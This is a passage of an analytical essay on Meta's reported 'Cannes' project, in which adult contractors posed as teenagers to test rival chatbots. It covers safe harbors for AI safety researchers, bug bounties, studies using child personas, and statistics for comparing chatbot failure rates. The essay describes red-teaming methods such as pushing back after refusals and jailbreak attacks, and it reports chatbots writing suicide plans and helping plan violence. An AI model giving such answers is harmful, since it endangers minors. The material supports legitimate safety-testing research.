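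The main statement of this position is a March 2024 paper by Longpre and 22 colleagues. They wanted AI companies to give people who look for harmful answers a safe harbor, which is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Many software companies already offered one to people who looked for security flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter with the same demand that month, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre's *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

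### What deters independent researchers

Finding out whether a chatbot will give harmful answers usually means asking for them, which the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited in 2024. A company that noticed could close the researcher's account, which the researcher might also need for other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot maker Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's system plagiarized existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's access without warning, explanation or refunds, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

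Researchers also feared lawsuits under the CFAA and under American copyright law, which lets companies sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. The paper's examples include earlier uses of the CFAA against security researchers, and OpenAI's argument, in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. None of the examples is a lawsuit by an AI company against someone who tested its chatbot for safety, so the fear rested more on what the law seemed to allow than on what AI companies had done.

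Some companies ran access programs for researchers but chose who got in. People who tested AI systems had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, while applicants without connections might never get a reply. Longpre and colleagues accept that a backlog of applications could explain part of this.

They also describe researchers who picked milder problems to study, delayed publication or shared their findings only with close contacts. Suicide, sex and eating disorders, the subjects of many Cannes prompts, are topics a nervous researcher might avoid.

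This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, most of whom stood to gain from better access. They didn't count suspensions or abandoned studies. They admit that their sample left out anyone the risks had deterred entirely, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. But they also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and they cite dozens of published studies of flaws in AI systems. It seems clear that companies' rules deterred some research, but nobody knows how much.

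### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Under the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorized under hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. The researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix them. They would also have to respect other users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and test only the systems that the company had opened to research. The promise would cover only civil claims, so researchers could still face criminal prosecution.

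This protection depends on the researchers' conduct, regardless of who employs them, so they might have to justify that conduct in court if there is a dispute. Someone who got harmful material out of a chatbot and misused it would gain no protection.

The technical safe harbor is a promise not to ban the accounts of good-faith researchers. It is harder to run, because the company has to tell researchers apart from other users who send similar messages. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A trusted outside body, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played this role for access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their topic, timetable and institution, and the company would check the registration whenever its systems flagged an account. Researchers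 who still lost access could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide in about 30 days.

Neither method suits tests with child personas very well. The registration form would include the researcher's API key, a code that identifies the account, so the company would know which messages came from a tester. Tests through a special API for researchers wouldn't show what the ChatGPT app tells a 15-year-old. A university could avoid both problems by keeping a sealed list of the testers' consumer accounts and showing it to the company only after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues don't propose this, but it would fit their idea of independent review.

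A critic could object that such promises would help people extract dangerous material. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbor covers only research done under strict rules. The first reason is overstated, because a published method for defeating safeguards can reach people who would not have found it themselves. The strict rules are a better answer, especially the requirement to keep a flaw confidential while the company works on a fix.

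Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add AI services to a bill that would protect research on social media. They also wanted it to extend a Defense Department program that pays for reports of security flaws to cover unsafe behavior by AI models. Several companies had indicated to the researchers that they would change nothing until the government forced them to. *Frontier AI Auditing* repeated the call for both kinds of safe harbor in 2026, but pointed out that companies could offer much the same protection by contract without waiting for a law.

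### What companies offer outside testers

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, and Google had none. Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and in response extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety. The survey did not cover Character.AI, and it predates the August round of Cannes by more than a year.

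OpenAI has since published rules that are hard to reconcile. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around safeguards. It permits evaluation and benchmarking, with limits on using the results to train competing models, and allows OpenAI to grant exceptions to approved partners. OpenAI doesn't define unsolicited safety testing. On a natural reading, anyone may compare how well ChatGPT writes code, but a tester needs an invitation to compare its answers about suicide. OpenAI's summary of the latest changes doesn't mention the ban, so the ban probably predates this version.

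Yet OpenAI's security bounty program pays outsiders for finding flaws, and its rules included a safe harbor for research on "model issues", which include getting the model to give harmful answers. As of late 2025, the rules took precedence over any conflicting agreement, so a researcher who followed them would have a good argument against the ban. But researchers had to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, confidentiality would end after the agreed period whether or not the company liked the findings.

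The bounties mostly pay for other kinds of failure. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March, mainly for flaws in AI agents, such as tricks that let an attacker hijack one. Jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, do not qualify, although OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. OpenAI's separate *Bio Bug Bounty* covers biological risks and pays up to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks, which work regardless of what the user asks. A researcher who found that a chatbot gave one supposed 13-year-old dangerous dieting advice would probably earn nothing from the last two programs, and would depend on OpenAI's discretion under the first.

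Research grants reduce the cost of testing but not the risk to the tester. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in API credits to academics, other research organizations and nonprofits, and lists red teaming among the subjects OpenAI would like them to study. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes a similar scheme, whose credits don't work in the Claude app. Neither company exempts researchers from its usage policy. The credits also don't cover consumer accounts of the kind Cannes used.

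Anthropic has improved on one weakness that the 2024 survey identified, the lack of an appeals process. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures cover all users, so they don't show whether researchers got their accounts back more or less often than others. Companies that want a fuller safe harbor can now adopt the standard one for AI research that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published in 2026.

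### Whether Meta could count as a good-faith researcher

Longpre and colleagues wrote mainly for academics, journalists and nonprofits, but the legal safe harbor they propose does not exclude competitors. They also want companies to promise not to restrict research just because it goes against the company's interests. Under that promise, OpenAI could not reject a tester just for working for Meta. The proposed technical safe harbor is narrower. It would cover people affiliated with a recognized research institution, and an outsourcing company such as Covalen probably wouldn't count as one.

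It is harder to say whether Cannes met the paper's definition of good-faith research. The definition comes from the US Justice Department's policy on hacking prosecutions, and the paper extends it to tests for any behavior that an AI company's usage policy forbids. Under this definition, the tester must access the system solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and the tester must use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

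**Purpose.** The word "solely" makes more sense as a limit on what testers use their access for than as a ban on private motives. Such a ban would exclude an academic who wanted a promotion or a watchdog group that wanted donations, as well as any company that hoped to gain from a test. The Cannes prompts that WIRED described dealt with harmful or offensive subjects, which fits a search for safety failures. The model comparison that Covalen described would fit too, but it could also have served Meta's product teams. Without the project's instructions or scoring sheets, outsiders can't tell whether the workers recorded anything else, such as which chatbot a teenager would enjoy talking to.

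**Harm.** Meta used adults in place of real teenagers, which clearly avoided the worst harm such a test could do. It is less clear that the project protected the adults. IBTimes UK reports that one worker told WIRED they had seen many things they would rather not have seen. According to Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*, workers also worried that a chatbot's reply might contain child sexual abuse material, which they would then have created or saved. The definition requires the tester to design the work to avoid harm, so one distressed worker doesn't prove that Cannes failed. Evidence of training, counseling and instructions for handling illegal replies would count in Meta's favor, but Meta has not published any.

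Requiring that the replies be used "primarily" rather than "solely" to improve safety would leave room for some commercial benefit. If Meta used them mainly to set safety limits for its own assistant, it could argue that it met this requirement. Its April report suggests that it used a comparison of this kind in that way. Longpre and colleagues do not specify whose safety has to improve. Teenagers who used Meta AI might have benefited, but those who used ChatGPT would not have, unless OpenAI heard about the failures. If Meta mainly used the replies to make its assistant more attractive, the project would not meet the requirement. Nothing published so far shows which use was the main one.

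Cannes might have met the definition of good-faith research, but the safe harbor also requires researchers to report flaws promptly. Meta reported nothing to the three companies, which did not know about the project. If the chatbots had refused every dangerous request, they would have worked as intended and there may have been nothing to report. But it is very unlikely that three chatbots handled tens of thousands of prompts without a serious failure, especially as a watchdog group posing as 13-year-olds had obtained dangerous advice from ChatGPT by August 2025, according to PBS. So Cannes very probably would not have qualified for the safe harbor.

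The reporting duty wouldn't have required Meta to ask permission or identify its accounts beforehand. The workers could have tested in secret, and Meta could have reported each serious failure to the company responsible soon after finding it. AI developers already do something similar with ordinary software. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other firms' products, including those it uses in its own work.

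### If the flaw is real, does the motive matter?

A defender of Cannes can object that a tester's motives are irrelevant, because a chatbot's dangerous advice to a child is equally dangerous whether a professor or a competitor discovers it. Security research has long relied on people who want money, and nobody takes a flaw less seriously because its finder earned a bounty. Excluding competitors could also leave some flaws undiscovered, because their larger staffs may find ones that a professor would miss.

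This is a good argument against excluding people who hope to profit. But a bounty hunter is paid for telling the company about a flaw, while a competitor may gain more by keeping quiet. Its own chatbot looks better if its rival's keeps failing, and a list of the rival's weaknesses is worth more when the rival doesn't have it. Meta's silence doesn't prove that it reasoned this way, but a rule has to account for companies that would.

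Publishing the results deals with much of this problem. An exception for public-interest testing lets a tester break a contract that others must obey, and the public can reasonably expect to learn something in return. Publication also lets outsiders check the tester's claims, which nobody can do with the Cannes spreadsheets. The Associated Press, for example, reviewed more than three hours of the watchdog group's conversations with ChatGPT, so readers did not have to rely on the group's word.

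Longpre and colleagues' conditions require a researcher to report a flaw to the company and keep it confidential for a period, after which the researcher may publish but does not have to. An academic will nearly always publish, because that is the purpose of the work, but a competitor could report the flaw privately and leave the public uninformed. If the exception were open to competitors, it would need an explicit duty to publish.

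Independence also matters because a tester can mislead people with accurate results. Meta could publish only the subjects on which ChatGPT did badly, or leave out its own chatbot's scores. A university or watchdog has less to gain from this, although watchdogs need publicity and academics may depend on credits from the companies they test. A competitor could compensate for its lack of independence by including its own product and having an outside body choose the prompts and grade the replies. The audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy already compares companies' failure rates by name.

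Excluding a competitor under those conditions would be hard to justify. A developer that accepted the conditions would lose its private list of a rival's weaknesses but still get the comparison that Meta said it wanted.

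## What tests with child personas can and cannot show

A comparison of chatbots is useful only if the scores reflect how the products treat children. Meta's defenders argue that the company needed dummy accounts to measure accurately, and advocates of public-interest testing would excuse a broken contract because the public learns something from the tests. Both arguments fail if an adult pretending to be 13 learns little that is reliable.

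Some researchers open accounts with a teenager's birth date and chat with the live product, as the Cannes workers did. Others have a language model play the child and message chatbots through their APIs, which requires no false birth date. Tests on live products come closer to what a teenager sees, while simulations are larger and easier to control.

### Adults posing as teenagers

The ChatGPT conversations that the Associated Press reviewed in August 2025 came from *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers opened free accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds: one suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one who wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each persona and spent up to two hours on each set. They also followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions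 and tried simple workarounds when it refused. After 65 minutes, ChatGPT had written a suicide plan for the suicidal persona.

The study's best-known figure, that 53 percent of ChatGPT's replies were harmful, comes from a test of the API, not from these accounts. The researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and marked 638 of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's own summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), mentions the API, but readers can easily miss the distinction. Vilcarino (2025), for example, wrote in Education Week that the case studies with fake teenagers had produced the 1,200 responses.

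On the live accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply. Through the API, only 36 led to a harmful reply at least once in 20 attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that hidden instructions in the consumer product made ChatGPT more compliant. Earlier messages in the same conversation, or the researchers' workarounds, could also explain the difference.

Common Sense Media worked with a mental health lab at Stanford to test Meta AI through accounts for 14-year-olds. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025), the group's head of AI programs, told a US Senate subcommittee that when testers' messages clearly referred to self-harm or suicide, only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis response. The Washington Post reviewed the tests before publishing its own story.

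*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar investigation of Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. One character offered a supposed 15-year-old a marijuana edible, and others encouraged the personas to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents. These examples show that Character.AI's safeguards could fail in these ways, but not how often they did.

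The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a larger study with CNN in November and December 2025. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Engadget counts 18 scenarios, while Desmarais (2026) counts nine, and nine chatbots instead of ten. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers used accounts in the United States and Ireland, so the 18 were probably nine scenarios in two countries. The researchers collected more than 700 replies, a little over 70 per chatbot. Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user 76 percent of the time, according to ASIS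 International, an association of security professionals.

### Language models posing as children

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 chatbot APIs using 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote about teenagers aged 13 to 17. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, following the clinicians' outline but adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the resulting 32,555 conversations on 22 safety criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to signs of suicide risk or encouraged emotional dependence.

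When a chatbot refused a request or set some other limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back. Everything before that reply was identical, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's behavior. Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 points on medication advice. Failures on these three criteria rose for more than 80 percent of the chatbots. Such a controlled comparison would be much harder for testers typing into a consumer app.

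The API also gave the researchers access to some models' reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. They had the full reasoning for nine chatbots. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66 percent of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but the plan left out something the situation called for, 58 percent still failed, compared with 14 percent when the plan was complete. For engineers, this means that teaching a model to spot danger isn't enough. The Cannes spreadsheets held only the chatbots' replies, so they could not have shown this.

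Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how 13 models answer questions from younger children, aged 7 to 11. They collected questions that parents and teachers had described online and rewrote them as 500 test prompts. They asked each question with no sign that a child was speaking, then with a hint in the wording, and then in its original form with an instruction giving the child's age. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Compared with the version without any cue, the hint raised the average score by 0.89 points and the stated age raised it by 1.67 points.

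To test longer conversations, Arif and colleagues had a Google model, Gemma-4-31B, play the child for five turns in each of 100 scenarios. Answers often got worse as the conversation went on, especially with weaker models, mainly because the chatbots gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase.

| Study | Who wrote the child's messages | Where the test ran | Result |
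|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate on ChatGPT | Adult researchers | Accounts of three 13-year-olds | Harmful replies to 45 of 60 prompts |
| The same prompts, repeated | Adult researchers | API | 638 of 1,200 replies harmful |
| Common Sense Media on Meta AI, reported by Torney | Adult testers | Accounts of 14-year-olds | Proper crisis help in about one conversation in five |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, reported by Engadget | Adult researchers | Accounts of 13-year-old boys | Eight of ten chatbots helped plan violence |
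| Mock and colleagues | A language model | 18 APIs | 43.3% of criteria failed, or 24.9% when told the user's age |
| Arif and colleagues | Adults, then a language model | 13 models outside any consumer app | Better answers when the model knew the child's age |

The failure rates in the table are not comparable. Mock and colleagues, for example, counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. If a chatbot failed each version 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would fail at least one of nine in 61 percent of scenarios. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but it still matters. When the researchers compared teenagers who accepted outside help with those who declined it, the failure rates for single versions were 19.9 and 23.7 percent, about half the overall 43.3 percent. The stricter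 count is reasonable for testing whether some teenager could get a bad answer, but it overstates how often a typical teenager would get one.

### Meta's complaint about the Wall Street Journal

The Wall Street Journal ran such a test on Meta's chatbots in 2025. It talked to them for months and found that they engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, according to TechSpot. Meta called the testing "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions".

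Meta was probably right that most people don't use its chatbots this way, but a test of safeguards has to include the rare conversations in which they matter. Suppose teenagers have 10 million conversations a week with a chatbot, one in 1,000 is about suicide, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 5 percent of those. That would be 500 dangerous answers a week, but only one in every 20,000 conversations, so almost any representative sample would look harmless.

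The Journal's tests could therefore show that the safeguards failed when testers pushed them, but not how many teenagers had encountered the problem. Meta's own staff had reached a similar conclusion, warning in an internal document quoted by TechSpot that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user gave their age as 13. In response to the Journal's findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play with its main assistant on accounts registered to minors.

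Cannes has the same limitation, since many of its prompts were also meant to get past safeguards. If Meta regards the Journal's method as too unrepresentative to show a safety problem, it can't use Cannes to show one in its rivals' chatbots. It is more sensible to treat both kinds of test as valid for finding weaknesses. Sending every chatbot the same difficult prompts can also show which safeguards work better on those prompts.

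Even that comparison can favor the company that writes the prompts. If Meta chose subjects where it had already fixed its own assistant, its rivals would look worse than they were. If the testers kept rewording prompts until ChatGPT failed, then sent the final versions to every chatbot, the list would be biased against ChatGPT. Having an outside body choose the prompts would prevent this only if it chose them before anyone had seen the replies.

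### Adults' guesses at how children write

None of these studies used messages that children had sent to a chatbot. Arif and colleagues checked their simulated child by asking three people to rate 100 of its questions. They rated 70 percent clearly child-like and 26 percent slightly off, and rejected 4 percent. A child psychologist also reviewed the benchmark and considered its scenarios representative of children's concerns. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians called the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. The clinicians knew they were reading simulations, and no teenagers checked the messages.

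Clinicians who treat teenagers are well placed to judge what troubles them, but teenagers may describe those troubles differently to a machine than to a professional. The wording affects the results, since even a hint that the user was a child improved the answers. A tester who writes like an adult may get an answer meant for adults and wrongly conclude that the chatbot neglects children. A tester who exaggerates childish spelling could make a chatbot look more careful than it is.

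Researchers could check this by asking teenagers to rewrite harmless prompts in their own words and comparing the replies. For prompts about suicide and sex, where involving minors would be hard to justify, they could use old messages that young people had agreed to share. Cannes had the same problem as the published studies, since adults wrote or sent its prompts. WIRED's examples included children as young as fifth grade, whose writing is probably harder for an adult to imitate than a 17-year-old's.

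### One message or a whole conversation

A single prompt and reply are quick to record and easy to score, but chatbots may behave differently after an hour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The personas were not children, but the results matter for any test of this length. In the consumer app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased towards the end, so a test that stopped after a few messages would have favored ChatGPT-4o, the older model.

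Long conversations make chatbots harder to compare, because each chatbot's replies change what the user says next. By the tenth message, two chatbots are no longer answering the same question. *SAFE-Teen* solves this problem for different replies to one chatbot by copying the conversation, but this doesn't solve it for comparisons between chatbots. A sound benchmark would need both identical single prompts and conversations with the same scenario and goal. It isn't publicly known how many Cannes prompts belonged to longer conversations.

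### When a difference between two chatbots is real

Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 prompts. The first fails on 50 of them, or 5 percent, and the second on 70, or 7 percent. Some of the two-point difference may be luck, since another 1,000 prompts on the same subjects would have given slightly different totals. If every prompt is unrelated to the others, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

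√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) = 0.0106, or about 1.06 percentage points.

The 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points. The second chatbot is probably worse, but the data are just compatible with no difference. A tester would need about 2,200 unrelated prompts per chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

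Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 scenarios, each written in ten slightly different ways. A chatbot that mishandles one version of a scenario will often mishandle the others, so the extra versions add less information than new scenarios would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 270 unrelated ones.

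| What the 1,000 prompts are | Equivalent number of unrelated prompts | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated prompts | 1,000 | −0.1 to 4.1 points |
| 100 scenarios in ten versions, ρ = 0.3 | 270 | −2.0 to 6.0 points |
| 100 scenarios in ten versions, ρ = 1 | 100 | −4.6 to 8.6 points |

With the scenarios, the tester can no longer say with any confidence which chatbot is safer.

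Sending the same prompts to both chatbots helps because the tester can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, both chatbots fail on 40, only the first fails on 10 and only the second fails on 30. The totals are still 50 and 70, but if the prompts are unrelated, the confidence interval for the difference in failure rates narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points, which rules out a tie. If the prompts are ten versions of each of 100 scenarios, and the differences between the chatbots have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 within a scenario, the interval widens to between −0.4 and 4.4 points, which doesn't rule out a tie.

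The 1,200 API replies in *Fake Friend* show how strong this effect can be. They came from sending 60 prompts 20 times each, and 638 of them, or 53 percent, were harmful. All of these came from 36 prompts, which gave harmful replies about 89 percent of the time. The other 24 prompts produced none, so repeating a prompt mostly gave the same result. The 53 percent figure has a margin of error of about 3 points if the replies are treated as unrelated. If the 60 prompts are treated as the sample, the margin is at least 11 points, so the rate for similar prompts could be anywhere from about 42 to 64 percent.

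The precision of Cannes therefore can't be judged from its size alone. If each chatbot received 15,000 unrelated prompts, Meta could measure a two-point difference to within about half a point. If the prompts were instead 150 scenarios in 100 versions each, with a ρ of 0.3, the margin would be about 3 points, and the two-point difference could be due to chance.

Running more prompts does not correct grading mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 harmful replies in 1,000, and a grader catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe replies. That adds 19 false alarms, so the reported failure rate is 6.4 percent, and nearly a third of the reported failures are safe replies. If the grader also caught 45 harmful replies from a second, equally safe chatbot but raised no false alarms, the reported rate would be 4.5 percent, and the 1.9-point gap between the two would come entirely from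 grading.

Such mistakes are likely because experts disagree about what a safe answer is. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* had an agreement score of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91 percent of cases, but most of those cases only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Where both the judge and the majority rated the chatbot's answer, their agreement was 0.66. The judge was also one of the tested models at a different setting, which could have biased the scores in that model's favor. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41, although the main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

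Arif and colleagues compared seven models and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their judge, which gave lower scores on average than the other six. Their finding that age information improves the answers is fairly safe, since the same judge scored every version. It is much harder to say what a score of 3 means for a child, because they did not calibrate the judge's scores against experts' ratings. When a company grades its rivals, the graders should not know which chatbot wrote a reply.

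### Results that go out of date

Even careful tests may describe a version of a chatbot that is no longer in use. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5's API with earlier tests of the same API in August. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as frequent as helpful ones such as suggesting outside help. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

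The Center for Countering Digital Hate repeated its *Fake Friend* questions after the launch of GPT-5. Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that the share of harmful replies rose from 43 to 53 percent. But the center's original API test of the older model also found 53 percent. The retest must have used a different sample or method for its baseline, so comparing the two 53 percent figures would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

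Serious tests of the same chatbot can produce very different results, as two tests of Meta AI show. In late 2025, it helped the supposed 13-year-olds with violent plans in 97 percent of replies. In June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reported that only 5 percent of its attacks on Meta AI's consumer product succeeded, the lowest rate of any consumer product it singled out. A filter stopped most of the attacks before the model could answer. Meta may have improved its product between the tests, but the audit also covered other kinds of harm and counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot produced the harmful content in full. The two figures therefore don't show how much, if at all, the product improved.

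To measure change, a tester has to keep the prompts, accounts and grading rules the same, and record the date and model version of every reply. Testing all the chatbots in the same week also matters. If Cannes workers tested ChatGPT in July and Gemini in August, an update in between could have caused a difference unrelated to the companies' general standards.

### Does the test need accounts with a false age?

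Tests through an API can show whether a model gives in when a simulated teenager keeps asking, or whether telling it the user's age makes its answers safer. API tests alone are not enough to support claims about the consumer app.

A chatbot's consumer app and its API can behave very differently, and neither is always safer. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. Steel and colleagues succeeded in 62 percent of their attacks on ChatGPT's API and 38 percent of those on its app. For Gemini, the rates were 62 percent on the API and 67 percent on the app. With about 60 attacks on each system, the 24-point gap for ChatGPT is unlikely to be chance, but the 5-point gap for Gemini could easily be. The ChatGPT app mostly ran a smaller model than the one available through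 the API, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the app was safer because of its extra protections or its different model. This distinction hardly matters to a parent, because a child using the app gets both.

These comparisons test the effect of the app, not of the user's age. Mock and colleagues tested the effect of age by running their conversations with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager and needed particular care. The instruction, based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent and failures on emotional dependence from 54 to 15 percent. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

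The instruction also changed which company looked best. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14 percent of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest reasoning setting, about 29 percent. With it, Sol failed about 10 percent of the time and Muse Spark 7.5 percent, the lowest rate of all 18. The new difference could be due to chance, but OpenAI's 15-point lead disappeared. A benchmark that ignores age settings can therefore rank companies wrongly on how they treat teenagers. The instruction only approximated the ones the companies use, since they don't publish all of them.

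The birth date on an account doesn't always change a chatbot's answers. When researchers asked about alcohol through a 13-year-old's account in 2025, ChatGPT appeared to ignore the birth date, PBS reported. An adult's account might have received the same answer, but nobody could have established that without trying a minor's account. Later that year, by contrast, Character.AI decided to close open-ended chat to minors, a change that a test through an adult's account would not have shown.

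To measure the effect of the age setting, a tester should send the same prompts from both minors' and adults' accounts. *Fake Friend* used only 13-year-olds' accounts, so it could show that ChatGPT gave those accounts harmful answers, but not whether ChatGPT protected them better than adults' accounts. There is no public sign that Cannes included adult accounts.

Meta's defenders are therefore right on the main point. To show how well a live product protects teenagers, a tester needs accounts that the product treats as belonging to teenagers. But these don't have to be dummy accounts. An operator could supply test accounts with the age set to 15, or an API with the same model, filters and age settings as its app. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for an API that matches the consumer product as closely as possible. A tester would still need some ordinary accounts to check that the special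 access gave the same answers.

Comparing the API with the app would require far fewer prompts than Cannes used. If a tester sent 300 unrelated prompts through each and found failure rates of 20 and 30 percent, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 7 points. A tester could therefore run thousands of conversations through the API and use a few dummy accounts to find out how far the results carry over to the app. Sending tens of thousands of prompts from dummy accounts would make sense only for measuring small differences or covering many subjects separately.

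### Would telling the operator spoil the test?

Advance notice could distort the results if it told the operator too much. The company could give known test accounts special treatment or, if it had seen the prompts, block them one by one. The rapid changes in ChatGPT-5 suggest that a few weeks' warning would be enough to affect the results. None of the studies with child personas compared announced tests with unannounced ones, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

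Two cases involving Meta suggest that warning a company about failures doesn't eliminate them. According to TechSpot, after the Wall Street Journal presented its findings and Meta restricted its assistant, the newspaper's later tests still found romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage. Common Sense Media gave Meta its results two business days before publishing them in August 2025. Meta said it had fixed the problems, but Torney told the senators that testers were still getting harmful replies on 12 September. Meta knew what the testers had found and had strong reasons to do better in later tests. But neither organization published comparable failure rates from before and after its warning, so the warnings may still have made the product considerably safer.

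Despite these risks, the tester and the operator could still agree to tests in the coming year without the operator learning which accounts the tester will use. The tester would also have to keep the wording of the prompts and the exact dates secret until it had collected the replies.

A tester who suspected that an operator was treating known test accounts differently could give it a list of half the accounts, keep the other half secret, and send the same kinds of prompts through both. If the listed accounts got harmful answers to 5 percent of 1,000 unrelated prompts, and the secret accounts to 8 percent of another 1,000, the difference would be three points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. That would be good evidence that the operator was treating the known accounts more carefully.

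Reporting failures to a chatbot's operator could distort later rounds of testing, because the operator can fix the replies to the failed prompts and leave similar weaknesses alone. Test designers can deal with this by dividing the scenarios in advance, sharing the failures from one part with the operator and keeping the other part for the next round. If the chatbot improves only on the scenarios the operator has seen, the fix was too narrow.

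## Contract and computer-access law

Hiding half of the accounts from the operator makes a test's result more trustworthy, but the tester has to accept the operator's terms of service to open each of those accounts, and opening them usually breaks the terms. The most likely legal problem for a company that tests a rival this way is breach of contract, which would probably cost it little. Hacking laws carry heavier penalties, but they don't apply well to someone who signs up for a public service and types questions into it.

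### What users promise when they open an account

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers most other countries, require anyone who registers for ChatGPT to give "accurate and complete information". A tester who gives an invented name or birth date breaches these terms by registering. Both documents also forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

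OpenAI's bans on unsolicited safety testing and on getting around safeguards predate its current usage policy. A copy of the policy printed on 3 October 2025 already contained both, so they very probably applied to the later months of Cannes. It is unclear whether they applied to the August round.

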